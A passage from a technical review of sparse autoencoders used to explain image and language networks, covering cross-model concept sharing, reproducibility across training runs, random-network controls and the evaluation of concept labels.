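FaCT is a better source on suitable settings, because Parchami-Araghi and colleagues took the classifier's accuracy into account. Set out by layer, with the dictionary sizes, their choices were:

| Network | Layer | k | Latents in dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 | Block 2 of 4 | 32 | 8,192 |
| | Block 3 of 4 | 32 | 16,384 |
| | Block 4 of 4 | 16 | 16,384 |
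| Vision transformer | Block 4 of 10 | 64 | 16,384 |
| | Block 8 of 10 | 32 | 8,192 |
| | Block 9 of 10 | 32 | 16,384 |
| | Block 10 of 10 | 32 | 8,192 |

At the last block, the transformer's SAE has twice as many active latents per image position as the convolutional networks' SAEs. An analyst who copied k = 16 from ResNet-50 might therefore get a worse explanation of the transformer and wrongly conclude that transformers are harder to explain.

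The researchers tried only a few values of k, so the table doesn't show the exact number each network requires. When several runs performed similarly, the researchers preferred those with fewer latents that were never or nearly always active.

The training data probably matter as well. For a ResNet-34 trained to recognise bird species, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used k = 16 at early, middle and late layers, with at most 2,048 latents. Accuracy fell by less than 1% at the last two blocks. A narrower range of pictures may require fewer concepts.

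### Looking for the same concepts in several networks

Latents from two separately trained SAEs can't be matched by number, since latent 40 in one has no connection with latent 40 in the other. If the SAEs were trained on different networks, the directions of their latents can't be compared either. Researchers have therefore trained SAEs on several networks at once.

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, gave each network its own encoder and dictionary but used one common list of latents. At each training step, they pick a network i at random, encode its activation A⁽ⁱ⁾ for a picture, and use the result to rebuild every network's activation for that picture:

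Z = TopK(W⁽ⁱ⁾(A⁽ⁱ⁾ − b⁽ⁱ⁾))

L = ‖A⁽¹⁾ − ZD⁽¹⁾‖ + ‖A⁽²⁾ − ZD⁽²⁾‖ + …

W⁽ⁱ⁾ and b⁽ⁱ⁾ belong to the encoder of network i, and D⁽¹⁾, D⁽²⁾ and so on are the dictionaries. A latent for "wheel" lowers the loss most if all the networks represent wheels.

The shared latents included colours, basic shapes, object parts and whole objects. Concepts common to all the networks also tended to be more important. DINOv2, a network trained without labels, had some features of its own. But the training objective favours common concepts, because a latent that helps reconstruct the activations of three networks lowers the loss more than a latent that helps with a single network. Joint training also produced shared concepts that separate SAEs had not found. The separate SAEs may have overlooked them, or joint training may have created them.

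Thasarathan and colleagues' study provides little evidence about architecture because all three networks were vision transformers. They chose the networks for their different training. DINOv2 learned from images alone, SigLIP from images with text, and the third network from class labels. Any differences in their concepts could be due to the training objective or the data.

### When the method forces networks to agree

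*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) makes the sharing stricter. It adds up the networks' scores for each latent, selects the k latents with the highest totals, and uses those latents for every network, though each network keeps its own coefficients for them. Like the universal SAE, it is also trained to reconstruct one network's activation from another's coefficients.

They tested this with DINOv2 and the image and text encoders of CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. For each latent and each encoder, they collected the 50 test images with the highest activity and counted the object labels. The alignment score divides the labels two encoders have in common by all the labels in either list:

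J = sum of min(a, b) / sum of max(a, b)

Here a and b are the counts of one label in the two lists. If one list has 30 cats and 20 sofas and the other has 30 cats and 20 dogs, J is 30/(30 + 20 + 20), or 0.43. The average scores were:

| Same latents for every encoder | Training to rebuild other encoders | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.80 |
| Yes | No | 0.73 |
| No | Yes | 0.26 |
| No | No | 0.17 |

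In the same test, the universal SAE scored 0.22, so high alignment depended almost entirely on forcing the encoders to use the same latents. Only 64 of 8,192 latents are selected per image, so an average latent is available on less than 1% of the images, and these images are the same for every encoder. The lists of top images would therefore overlap considerably even if the encoders represented different things. The score of 0.80 shows that the constraint works, but it is weak evidence that the encoders had the same concepts beforehand.

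Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also tested how well one encoder's coefficients rebuild another's activations. CLIP's image coefficients explained 56% of the variance in DINOv2's activations, compared with 69% for DINOv2's own coefficients. This is better evidence of shared information, but SPARC selects the latents using scores from all the encoders, so the selection already contains information about the activation being rebuilt.

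The explanation of a network can also depend on which others share the dictionary. When the researchers trained SPARC on larger groups of encoders, the share of variance that each network's own coefficients explained changed considerably:

| Network | Three image networks | Five image networks | Ten image and text networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.716 | 0.678 | 0.376 |
| Vision transformer | 0.671 | 0.651 | 0.492 |
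| Swin | −1.574 | 0.580 | 0.445 |

A negative value means the reconstruction was worse than always using the average activation. Swin, a transformer that applies attention within small windows, had a negative value in the group of three but not in the larger groups. DINOv2's value fell by almost half between the smallest and largest groups, although the network was the same.

### "Person" in pictures without people

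Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also used the shared latents to show where a concept appears in an image or caption. They labelled a latent with the most common object in the 50 images that activated it most, if that object was in more than 30% of them. To locate "tiger", they added up the activity of all the "tiger" latents and computed which image regions or words affected the total. If the image or caption has no tiger, these latents are usually inactive and the method highlights nothing.

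This failed for common objects. More than 500 latents got the label "person" and nearly 300 got "car", and the method then marked parts of pictures and captions that contained neither a person nor a car. If all latents were equally active, about four of the 64 latents active on any image would have the label "person". The researchers mainly blame the labelling. People appear in so many photographs that a latent for hats or bicycles could easily pass the 30% threshold for "person".

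Agreement between networks doesn't protect against labelling errors. SPARC uses the same latent indices for every encoder, so a wrong label applies to all of them. A reader who saw "person" highlighted in both DINOv2 and CLIP might take this as independent confirmation, even though both results come from the same labelling mistake.

### Do shared concepts come from the world, the data or the method?

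In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) object that universal SAEs and SPARC align only the numbering of latents, because each network still has its own directions. Their method first uses fixed random projections to convert all activations to the same length. One encoder then processes them, and a learned gate divides each latent between a shared dictionary and a private one for each network.

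The shared dictionary alone explained 54% of the variance on the same three types of vision transformer that Thasarathan and colleagues used, and the shared and private dictionaries together explained 60%. This small difference may understate how many concepts are specific to each network, because the training objective separately penalizes the shared dictionary's error, which discourages the private dictionaries from replacing it. Much of what distinguishes the networks could also lie in the 40% of the variance that remains unexplained.

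Zhu and Luo start from the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on rich data for similar tasks converge on the same underlying structure of reality. For example, wheels are common and help to identify vehicles, so any good image classifier might represent them. But networks could also learn the same representations because they were trained on similar photographs. Web photos often show wheels on cars and cars on roads, so two networks could learn the same mixture of wheels, cars and roads even if that mixture isn't a natural category.

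These explanations make different predictions. If shared concepts reflect the world, they should also appear in networks trained on very different image collections. If they reflect the training data, agreement should be high between networks trained on the same collection and lower between networks trained on different ones. If the method creates them, agreement should remain high even when the pictures are mismatched, for example when one encoder gets a bus and another gets a cat. Fitting SAEs to untrained networks is another way to check whether the method creates the concepts.

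Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each network, so nothing forced the concepts to match. They still saw many of the same concepts at similar depths in different architectures. This counts against the idea that joint training creates all the agreement, but the observation was informal. All the networks were also trained on ImageNet, so the shared concepts could reflect that dataset rather than the world.

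### An experiment that would isolate architecture

To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would train several convolutional networks and several transformers from scratch on the same images, in the same order and with the same objective. Networks of the same architecture would differ only in their random starting weights. Researchers would then train separate SAEs for each network on the same images, at several comparable depths, with several values of k and several random starts.

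The researchers would match latents only after training. For latent i in one network and latent j in another, they would compute the correlation rᵢⱼ between their activities on new images. Agreement between the two networks is then

M = average over i of the largest rᵢⱼ

The effect of architecture is the difference between M, the agreement between explanations, for two networks of the same architecture and M for two of different architectures. If two convolutional networks agreed at 0.60, agreement of 0.58 between a convolutional network and a transformer would mean that architecture matters little, while 0.30 would mean that it matters a lot. The same-architecture comparison is needed because some disagreement arises even between networks that share an architecture.

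Comparing different SAEs for a single network would show how much agreement is possible. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared dictionaries for the same DenseNet-121 layer with different values of k, using a stability score that is 1 for identical dictionaries. The scores were 0.76 at an early layer and 0.70 at the last one, so changing k alone changed the dictionaries noticeably.

Researchers could measure the effect of the data in the same way by repeating the training on a second image collection. For language, they could train a transformer and a state-space model on the same text and compare them. A state-space model carries information forward in a running summary instead of using attention.

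Different architectures often need different learning rates and training times to work well, so identical training may leave one network less accurate. The researchers would therefore need one comparison with identical training and another with equal accuracy. If architecture had a large effect only under identical training, the difference in concepts might just reflect how well each network had learned the task.

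## Are the concepts found in the network or produced by the method?

In the school bus example, the activation (3, 1) is 3 × (1, 0) for "wheel" plus 1 × (0, 1) for "yellow", and the two concepts contribute 3 and 2 to the score of 5. Another dictionary rebuilds this activation just as exactly. It keeps the direction (1, 0) but replaces (0, 1) with (1, 1), which a person might label "yellow wheel":

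(3, 1) = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1)

The score is h·w with w = (1, 2), so the contributions are now

wheel: 2 × 1 = 2

yellow wheel: 1 × 3 = 3

These also add up to 5, so both explanations are complete. Ablation can't distinguish between them either, because removing any of these latents lowers the score by exactly its stated contribution. The direction for "wheel" is the same in both dictionaries, but its contribution fell from 3 to 2 because the other direction changed.

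There are infinitely many such alternatives. For any invertible matrix M,

Dz = (DM)(M⁻¹z)

so the directions in DM with the coefficients M⁻¹z give the same reconstruction as D with z. SAE training narrows the choice by requiring non-negative coefficients and few active latents, but both school bus dictionaries meet these requirements with two latents each. If all directions have length 1, the coefficients add up to 4 in the first dictionary and 3.41 in the second, so the L1 penalty actually favours "yellow wheel" on this picture. Other pictures could reverse that. A yellow wall with the activation (0, 1) would need a coefficient of −1 for "wheel" in the second dictionary, which an SAE doesn't allow. The concepts in an explanation therefore depend partly on which pictures the analyst collected.

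### Training again from a different random start

SAE training starts from random weights, so a simple test is to train a second SAE from different starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for one layer of the small language model Pythia-160M. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same text in the same order. Paulo and Belrose then used an algorithm to pair the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one, to maximize the average cosine similarity between partners. They did this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions, and called a latent shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

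Only 42% of the latents were shared. In an SAE with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Training more SAEs on Pythia reduced the number of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the others.

Some of the unmatched latents had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting which texts would activate it. Its cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. An analyst who had trained only the second SAE might have missed this concept.

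A cosine of 0.7 is also a lenient threshold, since it allows an angle of about 45°. The directions (0, 1) and (1, 1) from the two school bus dictionaries have a cosine of 0.71, and the encoders are similar enough too, so both latents would count as shared even though their contributions differ. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated directions almost never reach 0.7, so shared latents are very likely related, but they don't necessarily give the same attributions.

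Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each and k = 64. For each latent, they computed the share of the other 95 SAEs that had a dictionary direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The average was about 75%, much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but Gerasimov et al. used a different base network, dictionaries half the size and a matching rule that ignored the encoder. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

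The unstable latents, which often responded to word fragments or punctuation, mattered less to the network on average. Removing them harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their lower activity. The largest contributions in an explanation are therefore probably more repeatable than a list of all latents would suggest. However, an unstable latent could still matter a great deal on a few texts, since these results are averages over many.

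Longer training helped in both studies, but in GPT-2 the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%. A larger k made the SAEs less repeatable, with the unstable share in GPT-2 rising from 5% at k = 32 to 12% at k = 80. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents, but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK at a similar L0. An analyst who wanted only repeatability would choose a small L0, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a small L0 blends concepts.

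Gerasimov and colleagues think that the runs often divide the same region of activation space in different ways, much as two SAEs could cut the circle of weekdays into different arcs. They tested this on artificial data with 100 concepts in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the concepts lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but directions in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable directions from one run also covered much of the same space as those from another. This is weaker evidence than the artificial test because the unstable directions spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, and regions that large overlap easily. The researchers don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

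### Changing the dictionary size or k

Researchers once hoped that a large enough SAE would find a network's basic concepts. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), a set of such concepts would have to be unique, contain every concept, and consist of concepts that don't divide into simpler ones.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of different sizes by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error. The error falls if the new latent adds information the smaller SAE lacked. It rises if the smaller SAE already had that information, because the reconstruction then includes it twice. The paper reports many latents of both types among eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, which range in size from 768 to 98,304 latents.

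A small dictionary may have too few latents for everything the network represents, so the missing information doesn't show that the method invents concepts. The duplicated information is more troubling, because some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller one and seemed to combine them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can represent them with six latents and activate "blue" and "square" together. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, and activate only "blue square", which is sparser.

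If an output gains 2 from "blue" and 1 from "square", the small SAE gives those two contributions, while the larger one gives a single contribution of 3 from "blue square". Both explanations are complete, but only the first shows that a blue circle would keep two thirds of the score. Leask and colleagues also trained SAEs on the dictionary directions of other SAEs. A latent for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They advise trying several SAE sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They are unsure whether basic units exist.

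Changing k also changes the dictionary. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues varied k for DenseNet-121, they found stability scores of 0.76 and 0.70. The score is the average similarity between paired directions from two dictionaries, so a score of 0.70 could mean that every direction turned by about 45°, or that 70% of the directions stayed identical and the rest were unrelated. For comparison, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues cite a score of 0.5 for TopK SAEs that differed only in their random initialization.

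Such comparisons are informative only if the SAEs start from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose warn that an earlier success in matching latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 probably depended on the SAEs all using the same random seed.

### Concepts with known answers

Repeated training can show that a dictionary is unstable, but not whether it is correct. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* therefore tested SAEs on artificial activations with 100 entries. Each activation was a sum of about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200. The SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct L0.

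When all 3,200 concepts were equally common, a TopK sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic test, where some concepts were thousands of times more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the others only 7% to 9%.

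These percentages overstate the failure on a typical input, because the SAEs recovered mainly the most common concepts. An SAE that recovered exactly the most common 9% of concepts would have the right direction for about 59% of the concepts present in an average input, and one that recovered exactly the most common 43% would have it for about 99%. The three weaker designs would still have the wrong direction for at least 40% of the concepts present.

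The concepts in this test occurred independently of each other, and *Sanity Checks* argues that realistic correlations between them would only make them harder to recover. TopK also did best on a benchmark with correlated concepts, but its advantage may not hold for language models, where partly random versions of TopK did nearly as well as the trained one.

### Replacing part of the SAE with random numbers

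The partly random SAEs test whether standard scores depend on the learned concepts. One kind has a fixed random decoder, so its dictionary never changes. Another has a fixed random encoder, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the dictionary. In the third, the directions can move during training, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. For BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160, the results were:

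| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The causal editing test tries to change the country a model associates with Paris to Japan while leaving the language as French. In a separate test of labels, a language model used each latent's label to predict which texts would activate that latent. Its predictions were right 90% of the time for the trained SAE and 88% for the SAE whose directions were kept near their random initial values.

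The second result is less damaging than it sounds. A cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37°, enough to reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a concept that was perpendicular to its starting point, so these directions can still learn quite a lot. A limit of 0.95 leaves much less room, and the editing score fell only to 0.681 under it, compared with 0.554 when the directions were completely fixed. Each partly random SAE also has a part that is free to learn. Probing uses only the coefficients, which come from the encoder, so a random decoder should do it little harm.

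Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 on editing. But the margins were often small, and with more than 70,000 latents, some will match a labelled concept by chance. A good probing or labelling score is therefore weak evidence that the SAE found the network's own concepts. *Sanity Checks* presents the results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

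Tests of single SAE latents could miss concepts that groups of latents represent together. *Sanity Checks* defends these tests on the grounds that analysts label and change latents one at a time. Even in tests with five latents, the trained SAEs led the best partly random ones by only 3% to 8%.

### Good labels for an untrained network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the base network instead. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and others had random embeddings. In a further control, they used the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with a new random vector every time the token occurred.

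A language model wrote labels for 100 latents from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether the marked words in other texts were the ones that activated that latent. Scores were similar for trained and random networks, especially larger networks, but near chance for the control with changing token vectors. Explained variance was also often similar for trained and random networks.

A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a latent for "Tuesday" and give it a label that accurately describes the text, even though the network hasn't learned anything about Tuesdays. Heap and colleagues found that latents in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts.

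Heap and colleagues conclude only that high average scores don't show that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found learned computations. They cite earlier work in which labelling scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones, and SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess networks than from random ones.

Repeatability may be a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply over a wide range of matching thresholds, although some latents still had good labels. In SAEs for the trained GPT-2, a large share of latents remained stable. Stability in that model therefore depends partly on what the network learned, not only on the text or the SAE's design. Even so, a stable latent isn't necessarily one of the network's own concepts.

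### When the true concepts can be recovered

Suppose that every activation is a weighted sum of at most k true concept directions, and that an analyst already knows the directions. If every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, each activation has only one such sum. If it had two, subtracting one from the other would leave at most 2k directions that cancel out, which linear independence rules out.

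This requires 2k to be no larger than the number of entries in the activation. It also fails if too many concepts lie in a space with few dimensions. Any three directions in a plane can add up to zero when multiplied by suitable positive or negative coefficients. So when two of Gerasimov and colleagues' 20 concepts in a plane are active, other pairs can produce the same sum.

Finding the directions themselves is harder and depends on which concepts occur together. If some pictures show wheels without yellow and others show yellow without wheels, only the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reconstruct the activations for all of these pictures with one active latent each. If yellow never occurs without at least as much "wheel", a dictionary of "wheel" and "yellow wheel" can also reconstruct all the activations. If the two concepts always occur in equal amounts, a single latent in the direction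 (1, 1) is enough, and the activations contain no information to separate them.

Training can also miss the right set of concepts when one exists. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the training objective, which has many local optima where training can stop. More runs or a better training procedure might help.

They would not remove the limit that Cui and colleagues found for concepts that aren't extremely sparse, because it follows from a formula for the SAE solution itself. The standard objective rewards an SAE for rebuilding activations in which the concepts are already mixed, whereas the analyst wants the concepts before mixing. Cui and colleagues propose a reweighted objective to correct this and give a theoretical rule for choosing the weights. In a real network, however, nobody has the true concepts to compare the result with.

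### Stable dictionaries and correct ones

Fel, Lubana and colleagues introduced archetypal SAEs for image networks in 2025 to make dictionaries more repeatable. These SAEs tie the dictionary's directions to typical points in the data, which keeps them within the region that real activations occupy. The random start then has less influence on the result, so two analysts who study the same network are more likely to get the same list of concepts.

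A method can easily be stable without being right, though. If every analyst used the same fixed random decoder, their dictionaries would be identical. Tying the directions to the data avoids this arbitrary choice, but it can also make every run repeat the same mistake. Suppose "wheel" is at least as strong as "yellow" in every picture, and each direction must be a weighted average of real activations. No such average can point along (0, 1), the direction for "yellow" alone, because its first entry is always at least as large as its second. Every run might then produce "wheel" and "yellow wheel", even if the network uses "yellow" separately.

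As another remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. But the extra training made some of its latents less repeatable, which suggests that a dictionary made only of stable directions leaves out something useful for reconstruction.

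Neither remedy takes into account how later layers use the activation, which could distinguish between the two school bus dictionaries. If a later unit computes ReLU(h₁ − 1), it depends only on "wheel" in the first dictionary but on both latents in the second. A unit that computes ReLU(h₁ − h₂) depends on both latents in the first dictionary but only on "wheel" in the second, where h₁ − h₂ is the coefficient of "wheel". A network with either unit could produce the same activations, so training an SAE only to reconstruct them can't determine which dictionary fits the network's computation.

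## Do the pictures and words attached to a concept describe what it responds to?

Analysts usually label a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most, a practice older than SAEs. *CoSy* (2024), a framework for evaluating written descriptions of neurons, describes both searching a dataset for such inputs and constructing them artificially. Network Dissection, an early automatic method, compared a unit's activity with pictures in which people had outlined objects, so it could only use names from a fixed list. Later methods use a model to write free-form descriptions.

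These labels can be wrong even about the inputs that activate a concept most strongly. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues named some of FaCT's concepts with CLIP-Dissect, which ranks words by how similar their activity patterns in the image-and-text network CLIP are to the concept's. The researchers chose the best of the top three words each time, but a concept they describe as "person with shirt" still got "rugby", and one they describe as "limbs" got "flexible".

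### A label that fits only the strongest inputs

Suppose an analyst runs 1,000 pictures through a network, and a latent labelled "wheel" responds as follows:

| | Wheel in the picture | No wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Latent active | 40 | 60 |
| Latent silent | 120 | 780 |

If the ten pictures on which the latent is most active all show wheels, the label "wheel" looks perfect, even though the latent is also weakly active on 60 pictures of plates, clocks and other round things. Most explanations that list "wheel" would therefore be about pictures without one. The latent is also inactive on three quarters of the pictures that do contain a wheel. Wheels appear in 13% of the pictures on which it is inactive, compared with 16% of all the pictures, so the absence of "wheel" from an explanation is only weak evidence that the picture has no wheel.

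*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows that asking people whether a label fits the strongest inputs measures only the share of those inputs that the label fits, so a broad label does well. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated test gave the label "stop" a high score, although the unit does not respond to most other uses of the word. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found a latent that is most active on the English phrase "living room" but inactive on the French equivalent. The label "living room" would fit its top examples but misdescribe the concept, which seems to be tied to the English words.

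The correlation between a latent's activity and the concept's presence across all inputs accounts for both kinds of error. In the wheel example it is only 0.22, even if we treat the latent as either on or off. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used this measure with online workers in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. Checking every picture in their dataset would have cost about $600 for a single neuron and label. Instead, they showed workers a sample with extra pictures that activated the neuron and probably contained the concept, then weighted the answers to correct for the uneven sampling. Together with a better way of combining several workers' answers, this lowered the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720.

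The workers were wrong about 13% of the time, even on clear concepts such as "lizard". When a concept is rare, this error rate makes most of the marked pictures wrong. If 10 of 1,000 pictures show a lizard, one worker would correctly mark about 9 and wrongly mark about 129 others. The best descriptions in the study came from a method that gives a weighted list, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", instead of one phrase. The study covered neurons, which tend to respond to more unrelated things than SAE latents do, so such lists may help less for SAEs.

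### Scoring labels with a language model

Paying people to label thousands of latents is too expensive, so language models usually write and test the labels. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) used a typical procedure. A language model wrote each label after seeing 40 texts, four from each of ten levels of activity, which makes weak activations harder to overlook. The test used 50 texts that activated the latent and 50 that didn't. Transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, scored better than SAEs, which reconstruct a single activation. Transcoder labels also remained more accurate on weak activations.

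A test with equal numbers of active and inactive texts is much easier than real use. Suppose a label leads to the right answer on 90% of each kind of text in the test, but in real use the latent is active on only 100 of 10,000 texts. With the same accuracy, the label would pick out 90 of the active texts and 990 of the 9,900 inactive ones, so only about 8% of the texts it picks out would activate the latent.

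The choice of inactive texts also matters, because random ones are often about something else and even a vague label can exclude them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds texts on which the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active. For "wheel", these might be texts about plates or steering. In that study, two language models wrote labels and each tested the other's, which guards against a model interpreting its own vague wording better than a reader would.

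A low score may be due to the latent or the label, so *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tests the latent without a label. A language model is given five texts, four of which activate the latent, and has to pick out the one that does not. The four activating texts all come from the same tenth of the latent's activity range. If the model succeeds when those four activate the latent strongly but not when they activate it weakly, the latent has a recognisable pattern only when it is strongly active, and a better label would not fix that.

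Label scores may also be too coarse for choosing between SAEs. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 language models, three SAE designs received similar human ratings and similar language-model scores.

### From a coarse map to pixels

For images, an explanation usually names a concept and shows where it is. ResNet-50 reduces a 224 × 224 pixel picture to a 7 × 7 grid of cells by its last block. The usual method takes a latent's activity in each cell, enlarges the grid to the picture's size and colours the pixels under the active cells. This assumes that each cell responds to the pixels directly beneath it. But every layer combines neighbouring positions, so a cell in the last block can depend on most of the picture.

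A single row of eight pixels is enough to show the problem. Suppose one cell lies above pixels 1 to 4 and another above pixels 5 to 8, and the latent's activity in the right-hand cell is

5 × (pixel 4) + 1 × (pixel 7)

If every pixel has the value 1, the activity is 6, and the enlarged map highlights pixels 5 to 8. Tracing the calculation backwards attributes 5 of the 6 to pixel 4 and 1 to pixel 7, so most of the activity came from outside the highlighted area. FaCT can trace this exactly because, for any given input, all its layers up to the latent amount to multiplication by one matrix.

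An accurate map can rule out a label that the pictures alone would support. In the instructions for their user study, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues gave an example in which "black" looks like a reasonable label until the maps show that only part of the black area contributed. But a map can't show which property of the pixels mattered. If it highlights a wheel, the latent may respond to the wheel's shape, colour or spoke pattern.

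### FaCT's consistency score

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also wanted to measure whether a concept responds to the same kind of thing in every picture, without relying on a list of human labels. Their score, C², uses DINOv2, the image network trained without labels, to decide what looks alike. A small version of DINOv2 converts each picture into a coarse grid of feature vectors, and another network, LoftUp, sharpens the grid to give every pixel p its own vector F. For picture i, the researchers average these vectors, giving most weight to the pixels that contributed most to the concept:

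eᵢ = sum of aᵢₚFᵢₚ over all pixels p

The weights a add up to 1 in each picture, so eᵢ summarises what DINOv2 represents in the part of the picture that activated the concept. The researchers then compare these summaries across pictures:

consistency = sum of sᵢsⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of different pictures

Here sᵢ is the concept's activity in picture i as a share of its total activity, so pictures that activate the concept strongly count more. C² is the average consistency of the concepts minus the consistency of a random concept, whose maps highlight arbitrary regions.

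The subtraction makes it possible to compare FaCT with methods such as CRAFT, which look for concepts in one class at a time. The random concept's consistency was 0.0005 on pictures from all classes, but averaged 0.4008 within a single class, because DINOv2 gives similar features to any two pictures of the same thing, such as school buses. Without the subtraction, a method that finds concepts class by class would score about 0.40 even if its concepts were random.

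At the last block of ResNet-50, C² was 0.37 for FaCT's concepts and 0.09 for the B-cos network's own channels. But the researchers computed it from only the top 5% of the pictures that activate each concept, using at least ten pictures where possible. A high C², like a label based on the strongest inputs, therefore gives little information about weak activations and none about pictures that contain the concept but don't activate it.

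They then asked 38 volunteers to judge concepts from a FaCT version of DenseNet-121. The study included 100 concepts from an early layer and 100 from a late one, plus 30 individual channels from each layer for comparison. For each concept or channel, participants saw the ten pictures that activated it most and rated from 1 to 5 how well the pictures matched a single understandable concept. Each FaCT concept appeared in two versions, with and without the pixel maps, and nobody saw both.

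Participants found FaCT's concepts much more interpretable than the channels. The maps helped most with early concepts, raising their scores by about half a point on average. One concept, for upward-facing curves, gained 2.5 points. However, this comparison focused on concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without maps. Some of them would probably have scored higher with a new set of raters even without maps, because each version had only about four ratings and a low average can occur by chance.

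Some concepts still got low scores. FaCT computes their contributions as exactly as those of other concepts, but a reader can't tell what these concepts respond to. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues don't know whether a classifier without such concepts could be as accurate.

### Judging one network by another's features

C² measures consistency with DINOv2 instead of human judgement, which is partly circular because DINOv2 is itself a trained network whose concepts researchers are still trying to identify. If the classifier and DINOv2 both represent wheels and other dark circles as similar, a latent that mixes them will score as consistent. If the classifier uses a distinction that DINOv2 doesn't capture, such as one between fine textures, a consistent latent may get a low score.

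The user study provides some independent support for C². For late-layer concepts, all 38 participants' ratings correlated positively with C², and for 20 of them the correlation was above 0.7. This makes it unlikely that C² measures only some peculiarity of DINOv2. But the participants rated only one network's concepts, and they may miss the same distinctions as DINOv2, since neither had to detect the ones the classifier uses. Repeating the calculation with several very different image networks in place of DINOv2 would show how much the ranking of concepts depends on that choice. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues leave open how well DINOv2 works for different kinds of concept.

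*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution about scores based on similarity. It tested an older score, MonoSemanticity, which measures how similar the pictures that strongly activate a latent are to each other. The score was similar for trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activity. C² differs in using pixel maps and subtracting a random concept, and it separated FaCT's concepts from ordinary channels. Computing it for an untrained SAE would still be a useful check.

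### Comparing latents with human annotations

Klotz and colleagues compared latents with properties that people have marked in pictures, which avoids the need for a judging network. They trained SAEs on the final outputs of CLIP and DINOv2 for two datasets. One has bird pictures annotated with 312 attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and the other has everyday scenes annotated with 80 kinds of object.

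To match a latent with an attribute, they count it as on or off and compute

F₁ = 2pr / (p + r)

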